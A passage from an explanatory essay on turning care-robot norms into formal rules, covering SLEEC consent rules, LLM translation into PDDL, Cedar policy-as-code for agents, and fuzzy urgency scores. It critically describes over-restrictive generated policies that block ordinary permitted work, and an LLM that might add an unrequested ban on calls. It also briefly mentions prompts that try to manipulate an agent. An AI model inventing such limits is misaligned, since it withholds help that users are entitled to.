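2. Measurable stand-in: software can't measure autonomy, so the group chooses something it can measure. ALMI's stand-in is the user's assent to a call. For the home-care agent, it is Maria's consent.
3. Capability: the group links the stand-in to something the agent can do. ALMI recognises speech, which provides a yes-or-no measure called humanAssents.
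4. Rule: the group asks what the capability is for, given the stand-in, and writes the answer as a SLEEC rule. Here the result is ALMI's original fall rule, with its temporary ban on calls when the user doesn't assent.

Each step can lose part of what people meant. Autonomy includes understanding what one agrees to and being free to change one's mind, and a single "yes" captures neither. The speech recogniser may then miss the "yes". The measure also has only two values, so silence counts as a refusal. The original rule therefore forbids a call when the user is unconscious.

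The repaired rule bans calls only for responsive users, so the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reaction. A third version would ban the call only after an explicit refusal. The table shows how the three versions handle five cases.

| After a fall, the user | Ban without assent | Ban if responsive without assent | Ban after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | Call | Call | Call |
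| Says no | No call | No call | No call |
| Is unconscious | No call | Call | Call |
| Asks "Where am I?" | No call | No call | Call |
| Would refuse, but doesn't hear the question | No call | Call | Call |

The repaired rule still bans a call for someone who is awake but confused, and confusion may be a sign of a head injury. The third version handles that case better, but it can lead to an unwanted call to a user who is hard of hearing. That seems acceptable after a fall, but the same approach would be wrong for a text to a neighbour about Maria's health, where silence should mean no. What silence means is therefore a separate norm, which people have to decide for each kind of contact.

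A repair to a formal rule can also be lost when the rule is implemented in software. When Calinescu and colleagues explain how to implement the repaired rule, they describe a guardrail that blocks the emergency call unless the user assents, except when a higher-priority alarm sounds. They omit the condition about whether the user is responsive. An engineer who followed this description would bring back the ban on helping an unconscious user, even though the formal rule was correct.

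The new measure also requires a new capability, so the group has to return to its list. If the group can't find rules and capabilities that fit together, Calinescu and colleagues recommend halting the project.

### Can a language model do the translation?

Writing formal rules by hand takes expert effort, and Dantas and colleagues argue that this effort doesn't scale to all the settings in which people deploy agents. A language model could translate the rules from plain language instead, but their survey reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and are the scores of two models. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without examples or extra training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task.

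The language is PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems. A domain file describes what each action requires and changes. A problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. In the test, a model received the domain file and an English description, and had to write the problem file. The tasks came from three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

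Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% were readable as PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, so a planner could solve most of the wrong ones. Suppose the home-care agent's goal is that both emergency support and the doctor know about a fall, but the translation mentions only emergency support. The planner finds a valid plan that doesn't include telling the doctor. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that a model may weaken goals or omit constraints and still produce a solvable problem. This is a particular danger for norms, because leaving out a prohibition usually makes a plan easier to find.

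Zuo and colleagues compared each translation with a correct reference file. Their program turns both files into graphs that link objects to the facts about them. It adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a way to rename the objects so that the graphs match. Many of the translations failed because the model had sorted the objects into types, which two of the three domains don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error, so the low scores were due to notation errors as well as misunderstood English.

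Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models about 60 of the benchmark's problems. The table shows the share of translations with the right meaning, without examples and before any repair.

| Study | Model | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
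| Zuo and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | 34.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 18.3% |
| Rosa and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 93.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% |

Rosa and colleagues prompted the models to follow the domain's typing rules, which addresses the most common error from 2024. The prompt can't explain the whole improvement, since GPT-4.1 mini received it too. But the benchmark has been public since 2024, so the newer models may have seen its problems in training.

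Accuracy is less certain for PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numbers and is therefore closer to a norm with a four-minute deadline. After repairs, 93% to 100% of the two stronger models' translations passed every check that doesn't need a reference file, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The matching test is strict and can reject correct translations. On the simpler benchmark, it accepted only 76.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's repaired translations, although all of them had the right meaning. The true accuracy for durations and numbers could therefore be far above 25%, but nobody has measured it for these translations. *PDDLCoder* (2026) avoids reference files because one description can have several valid encodings. It tests whether the resulting plans work, which is fairer to unusual encodings but is a weaker check on whether the model preserved every constraint.

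Rosa and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each translation was faithful to the English. They inspected 24 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 13, about what random guessing would achieve. The model had accepted 3 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 faithful ones.

Everyday wording doesn't seem to be a large obstacle when the task is small. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never written PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered 92% to 96% correctly, but each still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the impossible requests. If Maria's family asks the agent not to upset her, and the ontology has no class for being upset, such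 a model might produce a ban on calls after 9 p.m., which nobody asked for.

All of these tests cover goals and starting situations rather than norms. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that models write well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended property. They found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Some tools reduce these errors by asking the user about ambiguous requirements, or by splitting a long requirement into parts and translating each one.

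### From instructions to Cedar policies

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate whole sets of agent instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released as open source. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request. Software outside the language model enforces the decision, so a malicious message can't talk the agent out of it. The consent norm might look like this:

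```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendText", resource)
when { resource.isOutsider && !context.userConsented };
```

Cedar keeps no record of earlier events, so other software has to supply the value of userConsented with each request.

The pipeline starts from the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and any policy documents. An ordinary program converts the tool definitions into a schema, which lists the actions and data that a policy may mention. A loop then produces the policies:

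1. The generator, a language model, drafts a set of policies.
2. The "hard critic", an ordinary program, checks their syntax and whether they fit the schema. It also looks for policies that contradict one another and for vacuous ones, which have no real effect. It returns any errors to the generator, which can retry up to three times.
3. The "soft critic", which consists of two further language-model steps, compares the policies with the original text and scores them against a rubric.

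Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies formally verified, but the formal verification covers only the hard critic's checks. A policy set passes those checks whether isOutsider is true or false for Anna. Only the soft critic checks meaning, and Rosa and colleagues' audit of a similar judge gives little reason to rely on such a judge alone. It is also unclear whether the soft critic can block a bad policy. In Mondl and colleagues' diagram, a policy needs approval from both critics, but the text mentions only a quality threshold at the hard critic's step.

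The evaluation used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written a safety policy of 88 rules for the benchmark and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues put the same 88 rules through their pipeline and report that the Cedar policies cover more of them than the hand-programmed version does. Their main evidence is the number of recorded runs that the policies would have blocked.

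In one comparison, the agent had already run under the hand-written rules and broken none of them. The Cedar policies still blocked 167 of the 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of the 49 runs in which the prompt tried to manipulate the agent. Mondl and colleagues interpret the blocked runs as violating parts of the policy that the hand-written rules didn't cover.

Some of the translations may be faithful, but the block rate can't distinguish them from over-restrictive ones. Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a single policy that forbade every change would have blocked all 86.

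The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before it changes a record. If nobody in a recorded run could confirm changes, the second rule blocks all of them, as the approval norms did in Kekatos and colleagues' test on AgentDojo.

Of the 29 rules that blocked something, only 15 were translated from the written English policy. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the other 14 from constraints in the earlier researchers' program code, to make the comparison fair.

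Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not the agent's usefulness. They also warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way of work. In a more informative test, clinicians would judge a sample of blocked and permitted actions without knowing which ones the policies had blocked.

### Norms without sharp boundaries

Sometimes a norm has no exact meaning to translate. Suppose a norm lets the agent phone Maria's doctor without her consent if the matter is urgent. Some cases are clearly urgent and others clearly aren't, but people disagree about the ones in between. This differs from a verdict left undetermined by missing records, because even a perfect log of Maria's symptoms wouldn't settle where urgency begins.

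*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* proposes fuzzy logic for vague terms such as "dressed". Each statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which is not a probability. For example, a person in winter is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but "she is dressed" is fully true if she wears only the sundress and barely true if she wears only the socks.

The paper's example is the robot that opens curtains. It may open them if the user is dressed, or if she is undressed but highly distressed. To measure distress, the robot assigns degrees of "low", "medium" and "high" to her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and takes her age into account. Each fuzzy rule links a combination of these to a typical distress value Dᵢ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rule's weight wᵢ is the lowest degree among its conditions, and the final score is the weighted average:

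D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The same method works for urgency. Suppose Maria's pain is severe to degree 0.6 and moderate to degree 0.4, and that severe pain has an urgency of 0.8 and moderate pain 0.5. The urgency score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.68. If we apply the cut-off of 0.6 that the paper uses for distress, the score is above it, so the matter is urgent and the agent may call.

The main argument for this approach is that several mildly worrying signs can add up. A yes-or-no rule with a separate limit for each sign misses a person who is just below every limit. Users can also set their own values, because one person may feel dressed in a nightgown and another may not.

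But the final decision still has a sharp boundary, because the agent either calls or doesn't. If Maria's pain is severe to degree 0.30 and moderate to degree 0.70, the score is 0.59 and the agent isn't allowed to call. At 0.35 and 0.65, the score is just over 0.60 and it is. Somebody has to choose the cut-off and all the other numbers, and mistakes in them can be hard to see. For a 40-year-old, the paper classes a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium, and a heart rate counts as fully high only above 180. Those limits match the usual exercise targets for that age, but under them someone sitting still with a heart rate of 150 would also count as medium.

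Numerical scores don't remove ambiguity either, as the word "dressed" shows. The paper's formula adds up the highest score from each category of clothing, but its algorithm counts equal scores only once. If a user gives shirts and trousers 0.5 each and sets the threshold at 0.8, a person wearing both scores 1.0 under the formula and is dressed, but scores 0.5 under the algorithm and is undressed. The paper illustrates the method with this one case and doesn't test it on users.

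A yes-or-no definition, such as "urgent means pain of at least 7 out of 10", is cruder, but Maria can predict what the agent will do and an auditor can check it. The checking tools for SLEEC rules also need conditions that are either true or false. The two approaches can work together if the fuzzy calculation stays outside the rule. The rule then refers to a yes-or-no measure called *urgent*, which is true when the score exceeds 0.6. A conflict checker can handle this rule like any other, assuming the score reflects real urgency.

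The yes-or-no measure doesn't show how close the case was. An agent that keeps the score can treat borderline cases differently. For example, if the score is between 0.5 and 0.7, it could ask Maria whether to phone the doctor, provided that another rule covers what it should do if she doesn't answer.
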